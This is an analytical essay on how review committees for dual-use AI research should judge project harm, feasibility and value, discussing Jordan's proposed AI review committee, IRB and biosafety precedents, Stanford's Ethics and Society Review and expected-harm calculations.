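# What a Review Committee for Dual-Use AI Research Should Judge: Project Harm, Feasibility and the Value of a Field

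## Review committees and the proposal to keep their questions narrow

A research review committee reads the plan for a study before the work begins and decides whether it may go ahead. Most committees sit inside the institution where the work will take place, often a university or a hospital, and include both colleagues of the researchers and at least one outsider. In the United States, these committees developed to review research on people, animals and genetically altered organisms. By the late 2010s, many writers wanted similar committees for artificial intelligence research, though hardly any had worked out what they would look like.

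In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, proposed a committee that would judge the harm a specific project might do. It would not take up related questions, such as whether the project will work or whether AI research is worth having at all. Whether a committee can keep its questions this narrow, and whether it should, depends a good deal on what review committees already do.

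### What a committee receives and what it can decide

The researcher starts by submitting a protocol, a written plan of the study. For research on people, as Jordan describes it, the protocol covers the purpose of the work, why the researchers chose these subjects, what they will do with them, how they will obtain consent and what will happen to the data. An animal protocol gives the species and approximate number of animals, why the study needs animals and why it needs that many, the steps to limit pain, and any method of euthanasia. The current list is in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, part of the US government's online code of regulations.

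The committee's decision binds the researcher. The main US regulation for research on people is the Common Rule, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out a review board's powers under it. The board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or disapprove it. It can also suspend or end an approval later if the researchers break the board's conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The board must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. The institution's own officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not start one that it has not. The same applies to officials under the animal rule.

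Much research never reaches a full board meeting. The Common Rule exempts some kinds of study altogether. The chair or one experienced member can approve certain other minimal-risk studies alone, but only the full board can refuse them.

### Three committees and the fears behind them

The institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people. Jordan traces it to the crimes that German and Japanese officials committed in the name of research around the Second World War, which led to the Nuremberg Code and its requirement of voluntary consent. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical experiments that had put patients at undue risk, usually without telling them. The public later learned that researchers in the Tuskegee study had watched syphilis run its course in a group of Black men for 40 years, with no outside evaluation or safeguards. In response, the Belmont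 Report of the late 1970s set out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), and in 1991 the Common Rule made review an enforceable duty across 18 federal agencies and departments.

Public revulsion at animal experiments led to institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs). Jordan mentions the "Brown Dog" affair in Britain and a 1966 *Life* magazine article that compared animal research facilities to concentration camps. Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act the same year. Every IACUC must include a veterinarian, and their influence on the committees has grown over the decades.

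The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) originated differently, in response to a harm that had not happened. Johnson (1982) recounts its history in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress. In 1973 scientists at a research meeting discussed whether the new techniques for recombining DNA might accidentally produce something hazardous, for instance by making a harmless organism highly infectious. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee, and that experts hold an international conference. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed containment standards matched to the perceived, still hypothetical, risk of each experiment. NIH issued similar guidelines in June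 1976.

IBCs apply those guidelines locally. The April 2024 version exempts some experiments, requires only notice when others begin, and requires advance approval for riskier ones. All three kinds of committee are now common in research. Jordan reports that in September 2019 there were 11,913 registered IRBs, 1,152 IACUCs in the United States and 1,362 IBCs.

### Dual-use research

Some IBCs also review dual-use research, which is meant for benefit but has results that people could use to do harm. Sam Weiss Evans's *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022) opens with a case from AI. Researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had built models that predict whether a candidate drug is toxic, so that chemists can avoid toxic ones. They began to wonder about misuse when they were invited to a security conference. They changed the models to look for more toxicity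 instead of less, and in under six hours had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal. Among them were the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the models rated as more potent than known chemical weapons. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but said that the possibility of misusing their models had never occurred to them before.

"Dual use" is an older term in export law for goods with both civil and military applications. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish this from the meaning that matters for research review, which is a single piece of work that promises large benefits and carries large risks. They argue that the mere possibility of misuse is a poor guide, since kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes and nobody blames the manufacturer. They suggest testing for a demonstrable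 potential for large-scale harm.

US policy set its own threshold with the term dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2012 definition, which Jordan quotes, covers life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC rules in July 2026. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply the idea beyond biology, to powerful generative AI, including large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They start from an earlier definition in the National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report, whose wording is not limited to the life sciences.

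Evans thinks the threshold itself is a mistake because, if all research is dual use, special rules for known dangers leave the least attention for the areas where new dangers are most likely to arise. That may well be right about where surprises come from, but a committee still has to choose which protocols to review, and "all research is dual use" doesn't help it choose. Some version of "of concern" seems unavoidable for any committee that meets once a month and can review only a limited number of protocols.

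### Jordan's committee for AI

Jordan proposes an AI research review committee (AIRC) and thinks the IBC is probably its best analogue. The IBC is the newest of the three committees and handles the science whose hazards people understood least when review began. She sees AI research as similarly uncertain, because nobody knows the true risk of harm and systems might replicate or change in ways their makers did not intend.

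The Common Rule provides another reason, which Jordan does not use. Under the rule, IRBs should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Misuse by a stranger two years after publication is such an effect, so a committee modeled on an IRB would have to drop that restriction before it could consider dual use.

The biosafety analogy has weaknesses. IBCs began as a guard against accidents rather than deliberate misuse, and their central task was containment. Johnson reports that in June 1982 NIH's advisory committee decided against amending the guidelines to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already covered it. NIH had also found by 1978 that the early rules were unnecessarily restrictive, and in 1981 it exempted work with a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that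 served as host in about 80% of all studies. It is hard to identify an AI counterpart to that strain, a class of project so common and well understood that a regulator could exempt all of it at once.

Jordan's design has two tiers. A local AIRC at each institution would do most of the work, and a federal committee, the F-AIRC, would join in on the riskiest projects. She sorts projects into risk groups, and the group largely settles who looks:

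- A classroom demonstration on a system with no network connection needs no review.
- A laboratory that takes apart an existing low-risk system to see how it works only has to notify the local committee.
- A first test of a learning algorithm that adapts to signs of stress in people or animals, but has no contact with them, needs local approval before it starts.
- Deployment of an AI system without a dependable "kill switch", or of a self-replicating one on a loosely controlled network, goes to both tiers.

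Dual-use and defence projects should preferably go to the federal tier. Jordan's examples include systems for surveilling or constraining people, even if their developers first intended them for peaceful or domestic police use, and implants that could alter soldiers' cognitive readiness.

Jordan models the upper tier on NIH's national advisory committee, which used to hold public hearings on individual projects that raised unusual scientific or ethical concerns. By her own account, the committee lost that role in April 2019, six months before her paper, when NIH remade it as a body for broader discussion of science, safety and ethics. So when her paper appeared, half of the structure she wanted to copy no longer had the function she wanted it for. She does say that Congress would have to explicitly authorise an F-AIRC to review projects regularly.

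She asks for more members than any of the three existing committees must have, but fewer outsiders than the biosafety committee she started from. These comparisons use the minimums in current federal rules and guidelines.

| Committee | Minimum size | Who must be on it |
|---|---|---|
| IRB | 5 | A scientist, a non-scientist, and one person from outside the institution |
| IACUC | 3 | A veterinarian and one person from outside the institution |
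| IBC | 5 | Experts in recombinant DNA work, and two outsiders who represent the surrounding community |
| AIRC (proposed) | 7 | Experts in AI design and programming, and one outsider from the community |

Jordan adds a member to speak "for" AI as its capabilities grow, much as veterinarians speak for animals. The committee's membership affects what it can sensibly judge. A panel of mostly AI specialists is well qualified to assess whether a project will work, but that is one of the questions Jordan tells the committee not to consider. Such a panel is less clearly qualified to judge harm to the public.

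The application form would cover the research team and its expertise, the systems the project will produce, anyone who will interact with them, the duration and location of the work, network access and cybersecurity, and industry ties and conflicts of interest. It would also include a plan for publishing the results and a declaration about dual use or export rules. Another entry would cover "expected risks and benefits" to the research team and the relevant community.

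### Which projects, and which questions

Under the statement of purpose, an AIRC would decide about risks to human well-being, animals, the living environment and national security infrastructure. It would answer "narrow questions about the risk of harm and types of harm" that arise from specific projects. Jordan excludes technical feasibility, criticism of research methods, and disputes about the overall value of AI research from the committee's remit. She also excludes oversight of basic research that is "only provisionally related to AI in a hypothetical future".

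That last exclusion removes certain projects from the committee's review, whereas the exclusions of feasibility, method and overall value limit the questions it may answer about the projects it does review. Both kinds of limit are part of a committee's scope.

The Common Rule sets separate limits on which projects a board reviews and what it considers in a review. The rule covers systematic investigations that aim at generalisable knowledge and involve living people. It excludes journalism and oral history about particular individuals, whatever harm they might do. When reviewing a study, the board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but it must not consider long-range effects.

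A regulator can change which projects a committee reviews without changing the questions it asks. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August 2026, proposes a draft policy to replace the biosafety guidelines. Its main change in scope would extend IBC review from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to biohazards in general, including unmodified disease agents. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that the draft would also narrow review in some ways. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered, and a single member could approve some low-risk classes of experiment, which the current rules forbid. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the committee Jordan took as her model may look rather different once NIH settles the final text.

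Distinguishing the two kinds of scope helps diagnose why a harmful project went ahead. The committee may never have seen it, or may have seen it but lacked the authority to raise the point that mattered. Reviewing more protocols would fix the first problem but not the second.

Jordan gives almost no argument for her exclusions. She states them in one paragraph and turns in the next to which federal agency should lead. The nearest thing to a reason comes at the end of the paper, where she warns that review boards can become rigid bureaucracies that limit researchers' freedom and add time and expense to grants. A committee with fewer questions would presumably work faster. But her warning is about rigid procedure, and she does not connect it to the statement of purpose.

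Her statement of purpose could have cited the animal rule as a precedent for excluding method. That rule sets a similar limit, giving an IACUC no general licence to "prescribe methods or set standards for the design, performance, or conduct" of research. She also does not argue against the wider alternative she describes, a coordinating body proposed by Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach that would look beyond the scientific and risk-management side of new technologies.

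The application form makes the position harder to read. If the committee judges only harm, it is not obvious why applicants should describe benefits. Jordan may simply have carried the entry over from IRB practice, where benefit is half of the weighing. A more charitable reading is that she excludes only the *overall* value of AI research, so that a committee could still consider what one project is good for. The text does not settle it. What she does settle is that the committee should judge harm and should leave alone both feasibility and the worth of the field, and the benefit of the single project falls somewhere in between. About any one project, then, someone could put four questions to a committee:

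- How likely is the project to cause harm, of what type, how severe, and to whom?
- Can the project achieve what it sets out to do, with the methods it proposes?
- What good would this particular project do if it succeeded?
- Is the whole line of research worth pursuing?

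## Judging the harm of a single project

Every review committee still asks how much harm a project could do. To answer, it has to separate accidents from misuse and estimate how much of the harm would happen anyway with tools people already have.

In an invented example, a university team wants to train a model that detects early signs of a nerve disease from the rhythm of a person's typing. It will record the keystrokes of a few hundred volunteers, some of whom have the disease. If the model works, doctors could start treatment years earlier. But an employer could also secretly run it on job applicants' typing in an online test and turn away anyone it flags. Each person who loses a job this way counts as one unit of harm.

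### Who might suffer, and how

The volunteers are the easiest to think about because the team knows their names and has their signed consent forms. The job applicants are strangers who may never learn that the model exists. A clinic could also harm patients unintentionally by relying on the model too early and telling healthy people they are ill.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology research as only the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended side effects, such as translation software that treats men and women differently, so it would cover the employer's secret screening but not the clinic's false alarms. Jordan's phrase, "risk of harm", covers both. That seems right for a committee, because a frightening diagnosis harms a healthy person even if nobody meant it to.

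Accidents and misuse still need separate estimates, because the risk of one can rise as the other falls. A more accurate typing model would give fewer false alarms but also be more useful to the employer. An unreliable model might never attract an employer but could still harm patients in a clinic.

Kaffee and colleagues also wrote a checklist of eight questions for researchers. Four are about kinds of misuse: surveillance by companies or governments, military use, harm to marginalised groups, and deliberate manipulation such as disinformation. The typing team would have to answer yes on surveillance, and probably on harm to marginalised groups. Many other teams would too, because the questions are about whether anyone *can* use the work in these ways. The checklist should help a team think of a type of harm it had missed, but it doesn't help the team estimate how likely that harm is.

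Leaving the whole job to researchers looks unwise, given the results of the survey behind the checklist. In 2022, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked about prevention, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Only 48 of 256 participants finished the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in misuse than their colleagues, so the share of the field doing nothing may well be higher.

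### Putting numbers on it

For misuse, a committee can write the estimate as a product of three terms:

expected harm = P(project works) × P(misuse, if it works) × added harm

P stands for a probability between 0 and 1. Added harm is the damage that misuse would do beyond what the same people could do without the project. Suppose the typing model has a one in five chance of working, that an employer would misuse a working model with a probability of one in twenty, and that 1,000 more people would then lose jobs:

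0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 units

The figure of ten lost jobs is an average over many projects like this one. With these numbers, a single project has a 99% chance of leading to no misuse and a 1% chance of leading to 1,000 people losing their jobs.

The word "added" matters a great deal. Perhaps employers with the model would turn away 4,000 people, but could already have identified 3,000 of them from commercial data about prescriptions and shopping. The project then adds 1,000, and this difference is its marginal risk. A committee that charged it with all 4,000 would arrive at 40 units and might refuse it over harm that a refusal wouldn't prevent. If employers had no other way to find these people, 40 would be the right answer. So a claim about marginal risk is a claim about what other people already have, and somebody has to check it. (A long run of small additions can still add up to a lot,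 but no single project will show it.)

None of the three inputs is easy to estimate, and the chance of misuse is probably the hardest. If one reviewer thinks it is 0.005 and another thinks it is 0.5, their totals are 1 unit and 100 units. The formula can't resolve this difference, but it lets them see that they agree about the model and the job market and disagree about employers, so they know what to investigate. There is a separate dispute about whether a committee should estimate the chance of success at all, since Jordan rules out feasibility analysis.

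Also, attempts to misuse research do not always succeed. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, recall that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical journals. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale release it wanted. A reviewer who considered only whether anyone would try to misuse the research would have correctly predicted the attempt but overestimated the harm.

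Projects with the same average harm can also carry very different risks. A project with a 0.5 chance of working, a 0.2 chance of misuse and 100 units of added harm has an average harm of 10 units. So does one with chances of 0.01 and 0.001 and a million units of added harm. Few committees would treat these alike, and it isn't obvious that they should. Many people would give a small chance of disaster more weight than its average harm suggests, and a committee can reasonably do the same as long as it says so.

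### Scores instead of probabilities

Reviewers rarely write out probabilities and are more likely to score things from 1 to 5. Atanda and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, built a good working example of such a system for biosecurity research whose findings could help someone do harm.

Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher says whether the project is likely to produce hazardous information. If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher describes the information, the harm it might cause, who could exploit it and how severe the result would be, along with the benefits. This usually takes under half an hour. Within eight weeks of the start, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner, the team fills in a longer form, scoring several questions about likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and several about consequences from 1 ("negligible")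 to 5 ("catastrophic"). The team completes both forms again at the end, before publication, when it knows what it has found.

The managers average each set of scores and look up the pair on a five-by-five grid. A likelihood of 3 with a consequence of 2 counts as intermediate risk, and the grid's advice is to do the research but publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. At higher risk, the advice is to share results only with people who need them, and at the highest level, not to do the work. Managers can bring in independent experts, but the decision stays inside the organisation. Managers may also depart from the grid after weighing the benefits.

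Atanda and colleagues warn about how the grid treats small probabilities, and the typing project illustrates the problem. There is a 1% chance that its model works and an employer misuses it, causing 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. A project with a 0.01% chance of causing the same harm has an expected harm of only 0.1 units. Both projects get the lowest likelihood score, so the grid puts them in the same box. For unlikely but grave events, Atanda and colleagues recommend careful judgement and, where possible, a direct calculation.

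Averaging also misleads when the scores describe steps that must all happen for the harm to occur. Three scores of 5 and a single 1 average to 4, even though the step scored 1 makes the harm very unlikely. Scores are quick to produce and make proposals easy to compare, but they omit the information the committee most needs for the few proposals where a rare disaster is the only concern.

### The harm that an IRB leaves out

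All of this assumes that the committee is allowed to consider the job applicants. An IRB is not, because under the Common Rule it should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks "that fall within the purview of its responsibility". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* gives one example of such effects, those of a study on public policy.

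The regulation includes no reason for the restriction, but its example suggests one. A study of what happens when a state cuts a welfare payment might persuade legislators to cut it everywhere. If boards could weigh that effect, they could refuse any study whose likely conclusion their members disliked. The restriction prevents that. It also limits boards to matters they can examine. They can question researchers closely about what will happen to the subjects during a study, but they have no comparable evidence about what strangers will do with the findings ten years later. Both reasons are sensible for a body whose job is to protect volunteers.

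The restriction applies only to harms, however. Boards still count the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, and knowledge is important mostly because of what people later do with it. So a board can count earlier diagnoses for patients who never took part as a benefit of the typing project, but can't count lost jobs for applicants who never took part as a harm. That makes some sense if the only question is whether volunteers are running a risk for something worthwhile. But if the question is whether the project does more good than harm, the board is including long-term benefits and leaving out long-term harms.

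In practice, the typing team's IRB would review the consent form, how the keystrokes are stored, and what the team will tell a volunteer whose typing suggests disease. These issues matter, and an IRB is good at judging them, but all 10 units of expected harm would fall outside its review. An employer screening applicants is clearly applying knowledge gained in the research, so a board that declined to consider this misuse would have the better reading of the criteria. The criteria don't define "long-range", though, so one could argue that the term doesn't cover misuse a month after release.

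The typing project would at least go before a review board, because it records living people. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that boards such as Stanford University's don't count studies of algorithms, rather than human behaviour, as human-subjects research. These boards therefore never review most AI research. If the typing team used an existing anonymous set of keystrokes instead of recruiting volunteers, its board might not review the project at all, even though the possible harm to job applicants would be the same.

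### Jordan's risk groups

Jordan's committee would be free to consider effects on outsiders. It would first place the system in one of four risk groups to decide how closely to review the project. Jordan adapts these groups from biosafety, where they depend on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can prevent or treat it. She gives one set for AI and a parallel set for autonomous systems, which she grades mainly by how much users come to depend on them.

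| Group | Interference with people's or animals' decisions and welfare | AI example | Autonomous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Game software that predicts how a player will do and adjusts the game | Robot vacuum cleaner |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Autocorrect that weakens users' grammar; diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosis without it | Car that drives itself with a human ready to take over |
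| 3 | Significant, including to people's sense of self; developers should work on countermeasures at the same time | AI that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *AI* | Car that needs no human driver under set conditions |
| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a long way off | Superintelligence that replicates itself beyond human control | Fully autonomous humanoid robot |

In the formula's terms, these groups measure how bad the harm is, but not how likely it is or how much a project adds to existing means. Misuse comes up only in groups 3 and 4, as something developers should have countermeasures against.

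Jordan then combines the group with the kind of work to set the level of review.

| Who looks | Groups | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Local and federal committees | 3 and 4 | Deployment with no dependable "kill switch" or means of correction |
| Local committee, with federal review for advice on containment or remedies, and possibly an IRB or IBC | 3 | Self-replicating or self-correcting systems on loosely controlled networks or among the public; tests of autonomous systems in everyday settings; tests of kill switches in mature systems |
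| Local committee and an IRB or IACUC, with federal advice | 2 and 3 for AI, 3 for autonomous systems | Pilot studies with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
| Local committee, which must approve | 2 | First tests without contact with people or animals |
| Local committee, which only receives notice | 1 | Taking apart existing systems when the outcome is uncertain |
| Nobody | None listed | Teaching demonstrations on contained systems; buying commercial AI to study it or teach with it |

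She wants clear groups because vague criteria have led IRBs to make very different demands of researchers. So it is fair to ask whether two reviewers would apply her criteria the same way.

The two reviewers could easily disagree about the typing model. One puts it in group 2, with the diagnostic software it resembles, and notes that the model never responds to the volunteers, so this is a first test without contact and needs only local approval. The other thinks that losing a job is a significant loss of welfare and that news of a nerve disease changes how people see themselves, which puts the project in group 3. Because the study has volunteers, it would then go to the local committee and an IRB, with federal advice. Both readings are reasonable, so whether one body or three review the project depends on who classifies it.

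In the top row of the review table, Jordan lists groups 3 and 4 and then deployment without a kill switch, but doesn't make clear whether a project must meet one condition or both. If one is enough, every group 3 project gets the fullest review, and the lower rows that mention group 3 have no purpose. If both are required, an early laboratory test of a group 4 system fits no row, because group 4 appears nowhere else in the table.

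The drug-toxicity model that its makers turned to designing poisons is a harder case. A reviewer who graded it as a tool for steering chemists away from poisons would have described it correctly and put it in group 1 or 2. The danger came from a small change that nobody had proposed. The federal committee, where Jordan prefers to send dual-use projects, might have caught the danger, but only if the applicants had declared a dual use, and these researchers hadn't thought of one.

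Biosafety reviewers have criteria that are easier to measure. One category in the NIH guidelines depends on whether a toxin's lethal dose is below a stated amount per kilogram of body weight, which reviewers can look up. There is no such measurement for "significant interference" with someone's self-concept. Jordan's groups would probably work well enough for extreme cases, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-replicating superintelligence, but reviewers would disagree about the cases in between, where most proposals fall. A file of past decisions might help more with those cases than sharper definitions.

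### Stanford's panel

Stanford set up a panel to look at what its IRB leaves out. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gets its power from money. A large AI institute at the university doesn't release a grant until the applicants have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, describe these steps:

1. Researchers attach an ESR statement, from one to several pages long, to their grant proposal.
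2. The institute carries out its usual merit review and picks the proposals it would like to fund.
3. The panel receives only those. At least two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary perspective.
4. Each reader scores their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments.
5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It clears some proposals and asks the researchers behind others to respond.
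6. The panel's chairs correspond or meet with those researchers, and then send a recommendation to the institute, which keeps the final decision.

In the first part of the statement, researchers describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they give principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks and explain how their own design applies them. They have to consider what happens when someone else builds on the work or a company copies it, which an IRB is not allowed to weigh.

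The panel added the second part because early applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The ESR therefore departs somewhat from the formula, since teams must say what they will do about a risk and nobody has to estimate its likelihood. There is a good case for this, because applicants have an incentive to underestimate likelihood and a panel of professors will struggle to prove them wrong, whereas anyone can later check whether a team kept a promise about its design. The drawback is that a panel can demand precautions against risks too improbable to matter.

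Some researchers wanted to know how serious the panel's concerns were. One from medicine said that "the hard stuff is figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is", and that the panel hadn't helped with this. An engineer complained of having no idea how big an issue the panel thought it had found. The panel gave proposals a concern score, but it didn't show the scores to applicants and used them only to decide which proposals to discuss and which to send back. Sharing the scores would have been an easy improvement.

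In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back 16 of them, all six for large grants and ten for seed grants. Three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had been interested in vetoing several. It may have rejected none because the conversations fixed the problems or because it was too gentle, and the count alone doesn't show which.

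The panel's comments are more informative. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. It raised harm to particular groups most often, on 11 proposals, and dual use on eight. Researchers had raised dual use themselves in ten statements. This is decent evidence that outside readers notice risks that a team doesn't, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the process. It doesn't prove that the new risks were serious.

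The survey depends on opinion. Bernstein and colleagues sent it to the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and people from 23 projects replied. Of those who replied, 58% agreed at least "somewhat" that the ESR had influenced the design of their research. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67% (four out of six). Everyone who replied was willing to go through the process again, though 37% of those whose proposals the panel hadn't sent back would do so only if they had to.

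Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect. Only four could name a concrete change to their project, and one of their teams was thinking of rebuilding its whole research question around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of what the researchers thought beforehand, and that some people had applied to this grant programme because it included the review. The survey also left out the large grants, where the panel had sent every proposal back. It measured changes in design, so it can't show whether the ESR prevented any harm.

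The panel applied the idea of marginal risk too loosely. One seed project would build models to interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability research. The researchers recognised that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance. They argued that the project would add little to this risk because such states could already collect the data to train their own models, and they promised to work only on sustainability. The panel answered that identifying a misuse does not prevent it, and that the researchers were assuming malicious users would find other data and models more attractive. It then approved the project without asking the researchers to reply.

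The researchers may well have been right about rich states, but what a project adds depends on who uses it. A government with its own satellites gains little from a free model, while a poorer government or a private militia might gain a lot. The researchers considered only the actors with the least to gain. Asking who lacks this ability today and would have it after the project would have tested their argument properly.

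The panel asked more of a project close to the invented typing model. A team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to sense stress in people at work without physical intrusion. Its statement mentioned oppressive employers and repressive governments, and promised to take privacy seriously, but didn't say how, so the panel sent it back. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team promised to explain the privacy protections in its design, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk. The safeguard is modest, because an employer who wants to watch staff can build the sensor without the protections the papers describe.

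For its second year, the ESR gave applicants a list of the concerns that panels had raised most often, with examples of good responses. Bernstein and colleagues were also working with other funders at Stanford to extend the ESR beyond AI, and researchers in bioengineering, elections, data science and sustainability had expressed interest. They thought that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals before the faculty saw them. They were also arranging for teams to report each year on whether their project had changed in ways that called for another review. This addresses a weakness in the process, because reviewers who assess a project only before it is funded can't consider what the research later finds.

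### When the finding itself is the hazard

Some harms only become clear once there are results. The typing team can't know how well its model works on strangers until the model exists, and by then the decision is whether to publish the model, the data or the method. That decision also requires someone to judge a specific harm, and the people with the results may have their own reasons for keeping them private. A company, for example, could describe an embarrassing safety result as too dangerous to release.

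In July 2026 Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed a procedure for restricting findings in AI safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks a committee to complete and sign a template with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible that is, and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
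- how much to release, on a scale from fully public, through public with redactions and access for vetted outsiders, to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Whoever wants secrecy has to make the case for it, whereas in research review the researcher usually has to show that a project is safe enough to go ahead.

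The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert. The company still needs a named external reviewer if the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Navaie wants a standing body like an IRB, with recorded minutes, for claims that will justify deploying a system or making policy.

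The members sign a public log that shows the categories of material they have withheld, the level of release and the date for reconsidering the restriction, without revealing the content. Anyone affected can challenge the restriction, the choice of members or the restriction's continuation past that date. A new committee then decides, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. The log names the members, whereas Stanford kept the first round of comments anonymous to avoid souring relations between colleagues. Both choices are defensible, since a professor may be more candid about a colleague's project when anonymous, but someone should be accountable when a company withholds a safety result from the public.

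The template can work for the typing model with little change, even though the model is not safety research. The committee would name employers as the likely misusers and might recommend giving the model only to hospitals that agree to conditions. If that cut the chance of misuse from 0.05 to 0.01, the expected harm would fall from 10 units to 2, and patients would still get their diagnoses. The committee could reconsider if the law later banned this kind of screening and regulators enforced the ban.

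Navaie has tested a scoring rubric on eight research papers, but that exercise didn't test this procedure. The template also leaves out part of what a committee needs to judge marginal risk. It covers who might misuse a finding and how much harm to expect, but not what those people could already do without the finding. A committee could fill in all five parts correctly and still keep secret something that any employer can buy. Adding a sixth part would fix that. Someone other than the lead researcher should fill it in, since the lead researcher sits on the committee and may want the secrecy.

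## Feasibility and research method

The estimate of the typing model's harm used three numbers, one of which was the chance that the model works. Yet Jordan keeps her committee from judging feasibility or research method. Reviewers of human and animal research have argued about similar limits for decades, and much of that argument applies to AI.

### Why leave the science to others?

Often somebody else has already judged a project's feasibility and method. A funder's merit reviewers are specialists who assess whether a project is important and whether its methods can work, so a review committee that does the same may only repeat their work. In NIH's own laboratories, for example, animal committees do not judge scientific merit because separate expert boards do, under NIH's *Guideline for Review, Approval, & Post Approval Monitoring of Animal Study Proposals*.

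Many ethics committees also lack the expertise to judge scientific validity. *A maturity model for the scientific review of clinical trial designs* quotes earlier research in which members often doubted whether judging it was their role. Members with no training in biostatistics may only skim a trial's statistics, which could be worse than not reviewing them at all if others take this for approval.

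A second review of the science can also delay a project. Humphreys, Thomas and Martin (2014), in *Science review in research ethics committees*, interviewed 20 people from UK committees that review Phase I trials, usually a drug's first tests in people. These members thought they should examine and approve the science even when a more competent body had already done so and had the legal responsibility for it. Humphreys and colleagues compare this to double jeopardy. It can add time and cost without any benefit, though they allow that society may simply require it as a condition of research on people.

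A second review can also contradict the first. *Obstacles to researching the researchers* describes a team that wanted to study how scientists report randomised trials. A university panel had judged the project worth a competitive grant, but the ethics committee wasn't convinced that the research was necessary. (This is the team's own account.)

Even a competent scientific discussion takes time from other matters. *Scientific Review by the Ethics Committee* (2014) describes, from personal experience, committee meetings that the scientists dominate. Too often they think their review is finished once they have explained the science to themselves, but that doesn't settle the questions about risk and benefit that the committee exists to answer.

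These are good reasons, but some are weaker for AI. Jordan's committee would include AI specialists, so it would understand most proposals better than a typical hospital board would. The committee also can't assume that a project has already been reviewed for scientific merit. The *CTSA One Health Alliance guidance on institutional review of veterinary clinical studies* notes that the amount of scientific review in veterinary medicine varies a lot with the funder, so a board may examine a project more closely when nobody else has. A team that trains a model on its own department's computers may never have had a merit review.

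### Estimate it, borrow it or assume success

A model that doesn't work is of little use to an employer who wants to screen out sick applicants. So a committee that estimates harm from misuse needs a value for the chance that the project will succeed. It can estimate that chance itself, take an estimate from someone else, or assume that the project will succeed.

Assuming success may look like the neutral choice, and a committee with orders to ignore feasibility would probably end up doing it. But it changes the answer. With a one in five chance of success, the typing project's expected harm was 10 units. With success assumed, it is:

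1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units

Suppose the committee approves projects below 20 units and refuses those above. It would approve the typing project using the first figure and refuse it using the second, although the model, the employers and the applicants are the same. The refusal would rest on an assumption about feasibility, even though the committee had not judged feasibility.

To avoid this, the committee only has to decide whether the model's chance of working is above or below 40% (20 divided by 50). If one reviewer thinks it is 10% and another thinks it is 30%, they can approve the project without resolving their disagreement.

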